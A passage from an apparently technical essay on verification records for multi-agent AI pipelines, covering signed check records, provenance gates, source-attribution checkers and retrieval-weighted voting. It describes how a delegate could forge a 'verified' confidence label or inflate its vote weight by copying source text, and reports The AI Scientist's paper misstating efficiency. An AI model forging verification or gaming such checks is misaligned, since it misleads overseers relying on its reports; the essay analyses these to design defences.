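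In the contract case, the delegate is the attester and supplies the clause it relied on. A separate checking service could act as the verifier by comparing the clause with the signed amendment. The synthesizer, or the code that prepares its prompt, is the relying party. LDP's sample record doesn't separate the attester from the verifier.

Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several roles at once. Using these terms therefore doesn't make a check independent, and the record must include who held each role. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice by the party relying on it. One company may therefore want a human to check a result before it cancels a contract, while another accepts a program's check of the same result for a newsletter.

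RFC 9334 deals with facts that hardware and software can measure, such as which operating system a device booted. A similar procedure could establish which version of a model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is right.

### A fuller record for the contract case

Suppose the delegate that read the amendment answers "no" with a confidence of 0.84 and quotes the clause that sets the penalty. A review service in the company's legal department then checks the quotation. A record of that check could have eight fields:

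| Field | Entry in the contract case | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checked | "Clause 4 of the amendment sets a penalty for leaving before 31 December" | Readers mistake a check of one statement for a check of another |
| Checker | The review service, which uses a different model and received only the claim and the signed file | The delegate, or a copy of it, approves its own answer |
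| Method | Word-for-word comparison of the quotation with the file | A quick look counts as a thorough check |
| Evidence | Page 3 of the signed file, with the file's hash | Nobody can repeat the check |
| Result | Passed (the alternatives are "failed" and "undecided") | A failed or abandoned check looks like no check at all |
| Date and versions | 3 December 2026; qwen3-8b-2026.01; amendment of 12 May 2025 | An old check appears to cover a new model or document |
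| Scope | Covers the wording of clause 4, but not later amendments or the confidence of 0.84 | Readers extend the result to things that nobody checked |
| Signature | The review service's digital signature over all these fields and the full answer | Somebody invents the record, edits it or attaches it to another answer |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone edits the file, the code changes, so a later reader can tell whether they have the document that the checker used.

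A verification field must record the exact claim that was checked, because a genuine check can concern the wrong statement. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from The AI Scientist, an automated research system that was supposed to make neural network training more energy-efficient. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation, yet its paper reported better training efficiency. The system's automated reviewer tests whether a paper is consistent, for instance whether the methods match the results, but not whether the reported measure fits the original goal. A field that recorded only "review: passed" would therefore have been accurate but would have misled the reader.

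The checker's name alone doesn't establish independence either. Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the writing agent, so they miss errors in that evidence. The checker field above therefore includes the model and the material it received, so that the reader can tell whether the delegate and the checker share a source.

The confidence score needs its own record, because checking a quotation can't show that 0.84 is the right number. The evidence would be how often the delegate's earlier answers to similar questions were right when it reported about 0.84.

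### The false 0.99 in the fuller record

A delegate that wanted to send the false label from Prakash's synthesis experiment, a 0.99 marked as verified, would have to fill in the other fields of the fuller record too, and code on the reader's side could reject most attempts:

- If the delegate names itself as the checker, the 0.99 is an ordinary self-report.
- If it names the review service, it lacks the key to produce that service's signature.
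- If it copies a signature from an earlier record, the signature doesn't match the new answer.
- If the service really did check the answer, the scope field shows that the check didn't cover the score.

The delegate could also list the 0.99 itself as the claim it checked, but it would then need a long series of past answers as evidence. A delegate that is right less than 99% of the time has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake, since 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495. A record of 15 or 50 right answers is therefore far too short to establish 0.99.

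A careless or dishonest checker can defeat all these tests. If the review service signs "passed" without opening the file, the signature is still valid, because it shows only who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. A stolen key or collusion between the delegate's owner and the checker's owner has the same effect.

An honest check may also justify much less than 0.99. Suppose the delegate is right on 55% of questions and the checker passes every right answer. For 99% of the passed answers to be right, the checker can let through only about 1.2% of the wrong ones:

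0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.012) ≈ 0.99

If the checker catches 90% of the wrong answers, which would be a good result, only 92% of the answers it passes are right. A reader therefore needs the checker's track record as well as the delegate's.

Random rechecks build that record with little work. If the operator repeats a random 5% of all checks, and a checker has signed for 50 checks it never made, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. The recheck exposes the false signature only if the answer was wrong or the evidence entry doesn't hold up. Somebody also has to do the rechecking, so the operator must eventually rely on a direct measurement or on a party it has chosen to trust.

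### Checking the text against its sources

Some systems don't ask for a verification mark at all and check the text themselves. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built one for debates between agents, where the summarizing model may invent an agreement that the agents never reached. They call it the Active Provenance Gate. It puts the transcript, the retrieved documents and the agents' private notes into a fixed collection. Gemini 3 Flash writes a summary, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges for each sentence whether the collection supports it. The score is called provenance fidelity:

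PF = supported sentences / all sentences

If PF is below 0.95, the writing model gets a list of the unsupported sentences and tries again. After three failed drafts, the system publishes a "divergence report" listing the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources. In a summary of fewer than 20 sentences, one unsupported sentence puts PF below 0.95.

Masłowski and Chudziak tested the gate on 90 simulated debates in which a crisis committee had to divide a fixed budget.

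| Debates | PF of first draft | PF of last draft | Ended in a divergence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conflict | 0.288 | 0.617 | 75% |
| Low conflict | 0.183 | 0.586 | 60% |

The corrections more than doubled the share of supported sentences, but most summaries still failed. The first drafts were probably worse than usual, because the prompt pushed the writing model towards a consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The same model also guided the corrections and measured their success, so the gains may partly reflect its own preferences. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity. They also note that the gate checks a summary only against the debate, so it would pass a mistake the agents made there.

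When Gemini 3 Flash was both writer and auditor, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro audited the same texts, it gave them a PF of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the outputs that tried to reconcile the irreconcilable. A "peer_verified" mark from a copy of the writing model would have been nearly worthless here. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a different model and a stronger one, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered.

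Readers seem to accept a report that openly admits failure. In a study with 33 participants, most of them students or graduates, the divergence report on a deadlocked debate scored 3.27 out of 5 for trust and the ordinary summary scored 2.45, although two thirds of participants found the ordinary summaries more fluent.

A sentence can also be supported by the collection but name the wrong source. For example, an answer may say that a patient's chart shows a drug reduced deaths, when the finding comes from a clinical trial. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) checks for this error in medical agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The system splits an answer into single claims and finds the tool output most similar to each. A small language model helps judge whether that output supports the claim, and a separate step compares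 the output's source with the one named in the answer. The system blocks the whole answer if any claim fails.

On 361 test claims, ProvenanceGuard caught 138 of the 139 that it should have blocked, but it also blocked 67 of the 222 supported ones. Its combined score for precision and recall (F1) was 0.802. MiniCheck, a checker that ignores where evidence comes from, reached 0.783, and the difference could be chance. The advantage of ProvenanceGuard is therefore that it identifies sources, and it does so reliably only when there are few to choose from:

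| Test | Right source |
|---|---|
| Main test, at most two candidate sources per claim | 85.8% |
| Harder test, many similar candidates | 50.3% |

On the harder test, ProvenanceGuard got both the source and the source's relation to the claim right in only 22.9% of cases. The figure fell to 12.7% when the candidates included a similar record for the wrong patient. It detected all 50 attributions that the researchers had deliberately swapped, but each was an obvious swap between a patient's record and the medical literature.

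The system can also repair blocked answers. It blocked 173 of 281, and all 173 passed after revision, but in 144 of them it had replaced the unverified content with a cautious response that made no factual claim. A "passed" mark on such an answer is accurate but gives the synthesizer no information.

### Measuring the agents and their searches

A system can also base its trust in a claim on the history of everything that handled it. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) adapts the methods Islamic scholars used to assess reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Each report came with an *isnad*, the chain of people who had passed it on, and a separate discipline, *rijal*, graded those people. In Raja's framework, the chain consists of sources, programs, models and human contributors. A registry gives each of them a separate grade for each subject, which can be reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected.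 The whole chain normally takes the lowest grade among its members, and a chain with a gap is graded "weak" at best. A new version of a model starts without a grade.

The system checks the content separately by comparing each claim with the knowledge base, and returns "consistent", "contradiction" or "unverifiable". It then uses a fixed table to combine this result with the chain's grade and determine whether to serve the claim, send it to a human or quarantine it. A claim from a fully reliable chain that contradicts the knowledge base goes to a human, because either the claim or the existing entry may be wrong.

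Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with errors inserted at known rates. The framework quarantined all 4,057 test claims whose chain contained a rejected component, so the rule worked as programmed. But it also quarantined many intact claims. The component behind these rejections corrupted 15% of the claims it handled, so roughly 70 to 84% of the quarantined claims were intact, even if other components added errors independently.

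The registry found the right grade for three of the four components but never graded the worst one, which corrupted 18% of its claims. Raja attributes this to the calibration data containing too few of that component's claims. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the experiment assigned components uniformly at random, which should have produced thousands of such claims. Whatever the cause, operators need to watch for components that stay ungraded, because a missing grade can hide a bad record.

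The biggest limitation was the content check, which mostly measured word overlap and returned "unverifiable" for most claims. In the main comparison, the system served only 4.8% of the claims. None of these contained an inserted error, but there were too few for Raja to compare the framework fairly with a simpler method. The registry also can't detect when a provider changes a hosted model without changing its version name, so Raja recommends regular re-evaluation.

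Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measure something simpler. They have a search agent answer the same question eight times and weight each vote by how much of the answer's wording occurs in a document that the agent retrieved:

weight = highest value, over all retrieved documents, of (answer words found in the document / all answer words)

"Answer" here means the agent's final explanation, not just the name or number it gives. The surrounding software logs the documents, so an agent can't make its answer count for more by sounding certain.

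Token probabilities, the usual alternative, are a poor guide to whether a search agent's answer is right. A model assigns a high probability to any words it copies from a document in its prompt, even if the document is irrelevant. In the median run, 93% of the content tokens also occurred in the retrieved documents. As a result, right and wrong answers to the same question had similar confidence scores.

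The table shows results for one agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a fixed set of documents.

| Voting method | All 830 questions | 122 questions that only one or two of eight runs got right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 62.0% | – |
| Weighted by token probability | 65.7% | 49.2% |
| Weighted by overlap with retrieved documents | 71.1% | 84.4% |

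Across four tests and five models, overlap with retrieved documents was the best method in 18 of 20 combinations and tied for best in the other two. Most combinations had at most 150 questions, and a few of the leads were only one question, so the consistent pattern is more convincing than any one of the small gains.

The overlap shows that the words occur in a source, not that the source supports the conclusion. On 26 of the 616 questions where at least one run was right, a wrong answer won the vote. In 24 of these cases, the winning run had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion. A planted document would raise the weight of every answer copied from it. A delegate that knew the rule could also raise its answer's weight by copying whole sentences into its explanation. Several answers can match the same document equally well without being independent, as with the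 five readers of one memo.

### What A2A carries

A2A 1.0 can carry most of the fuller record but doesn't define one. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the protocol's optional signatures are for the card that describes an agent. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents collaborate on the basis of "declared capabilities" and don't have to share their plans or how their tools work. The reader therefore can't inspect how an agent reached its answer and depends even more on outside checks.

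A2A calls the result of a task an *artifact*. The docs.rs documentation for *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, a third-party library for the protocol, shows no artifact field for a signature or a verification result, but an artifact can list extensions. Developers could define the fuller record as an extension, which both agents would have to support.

HumanAssisted's *Exchange Signed Artifacts* describes JACS, an existing add-on library that each agent uses to sign its output and refer to the signed output of the previous step. The resulting chain of custody is similar to LDP's lineage but harder to forge. It shows which agent passed on what, but does not show whether the content is true.

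### Who applies the rule

Hu, in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gives a reason to keep verification status out of free prose: summaries can lose notes of doubt, so the status should travel as structured data. The structure helps only if something acts on it reliably, and language models often don't, as Kwon's passive tags showed. Ordinary code should therefore process the record before the synthesizer sees it. A reasonable set of rules would be:

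1. If the signature is missing or invalid, remove the verification mark.
2. If the delegate checked itself, present the result as a self-report.
3. If the stated confidence is higher than the delegate's past accuracy at that level of confidence, show the past accuracy instead.
4. If the delegate has no track record, show no confidence score.
5. If a check failed, show the failure and the reason.

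In the worked calculation, the third rule would replace delegate C's 99% confidence with the 55% its record supports, reducing C's weight from 4.60 to 0.20. Using a delegate's past accuracy at the same confidence level, rather than its overall average, preserves a high score for a delegate that is right whenever it reports 99%.

LDP's new fields are optional so that older delegates keep working. The code therefore has to treat a missing record as "unverified", because otherwise a delegate with a poor record could gain by leaving it out.

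For synthesis, it is usually better to withhold an unsupported label than to withhold the answer. ProvenanceGuard and Raja's framework withhold answers or claims, and both lose much good material. If the code removes only the label, the synthesizer can still read the answer, as in the no-provenance baseline, which did about as well as accurate labels in Prakash's experiment. Blocking the answer makes more sense at the end of the process, when the alternative is to publish an unsupported claim or act on it.

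The synthesizer has to make some judgments itself, because code can't easily determine whether clause 4 overrides the main contract or whether a check of the quotation answers the company's question. For these, the synthesizer should see the claim and the scope of the check in words. Code can confirm that the review service signed the record and that the hash matches the amendment, so it should decide which marks and scores reach the prompt.

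The Active Provenance Gate divides the work in a similar way. A model judges the sentences, and a program applies the 0.95 threshold even if the model's overall verdict is positive. This prevents the model from approving a summary after finding too many faults in it, but the program can't detect when the model has misjudged a sentence.

### Costs and benefits

The record itself adds little overhead. Prakash reports that the new LDP fields increase a task message from 972 to 1,497 bytes and that validation takes 0.45 microseconds. These figures are for a contract that sets a budget and a deadline, and for checking those two limits. They don't include the work of finding out whether an answer is right, which varies enormously. Kook and colleagues' overlap measure takes about 0.3 milliseconds per run, and ProvenanceGuard needed about half a second per answer, including repair. The Active Provenance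 Gate calls a strong model up to three times per summary, and a lawyer doing the check may need an hour.

A check is worth its price if

w × c × L > (1 − w) × f × R + K

Here w is the share of wrong claims, c is the share of those the check catches, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong claim. f is the share of right claims the check rejects, R is the loss from rejecting a right claim, and K is the resources the check uses.

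In ProvenanceGuard's main test, 38.5% of the claims should have been blocked. At that rate, if K is negligible, the check is worthwhile when accepting a wrong claim does at least about half as much harm as rejecting a right one. If only 5% of the claims were wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, accepting a wrong claim would have to do almost six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A checker that rejects many good claims therefore becomes harder to justify as the delegates improve, unless accepting a wrong claim is very harmful.

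Rasheed and colleagues argue that detailed records save money overall. Without them, a reviewer has to reconstruct from logs how a system reached its conclusion, which took evaluators of The AI Scientist hours. They propose measuring how many minutes an expert needs to verify each claim, and they want checking a report to take far less effort than producing it. They don't measure how much their design would save, but the fuller record should help in the contract case, where a lawyer who gets the file, the page and the exact claim can check the quotation in a few minutes.

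The system can save more by checking only the labels that could change its decision. In the worked calculation, a 99% label on C's answer changes a majority vote only when A and B agree with each other and contradict C. This happens on about 32% of questions, so the system could skip the check on the other two thirds without affecting any decision.
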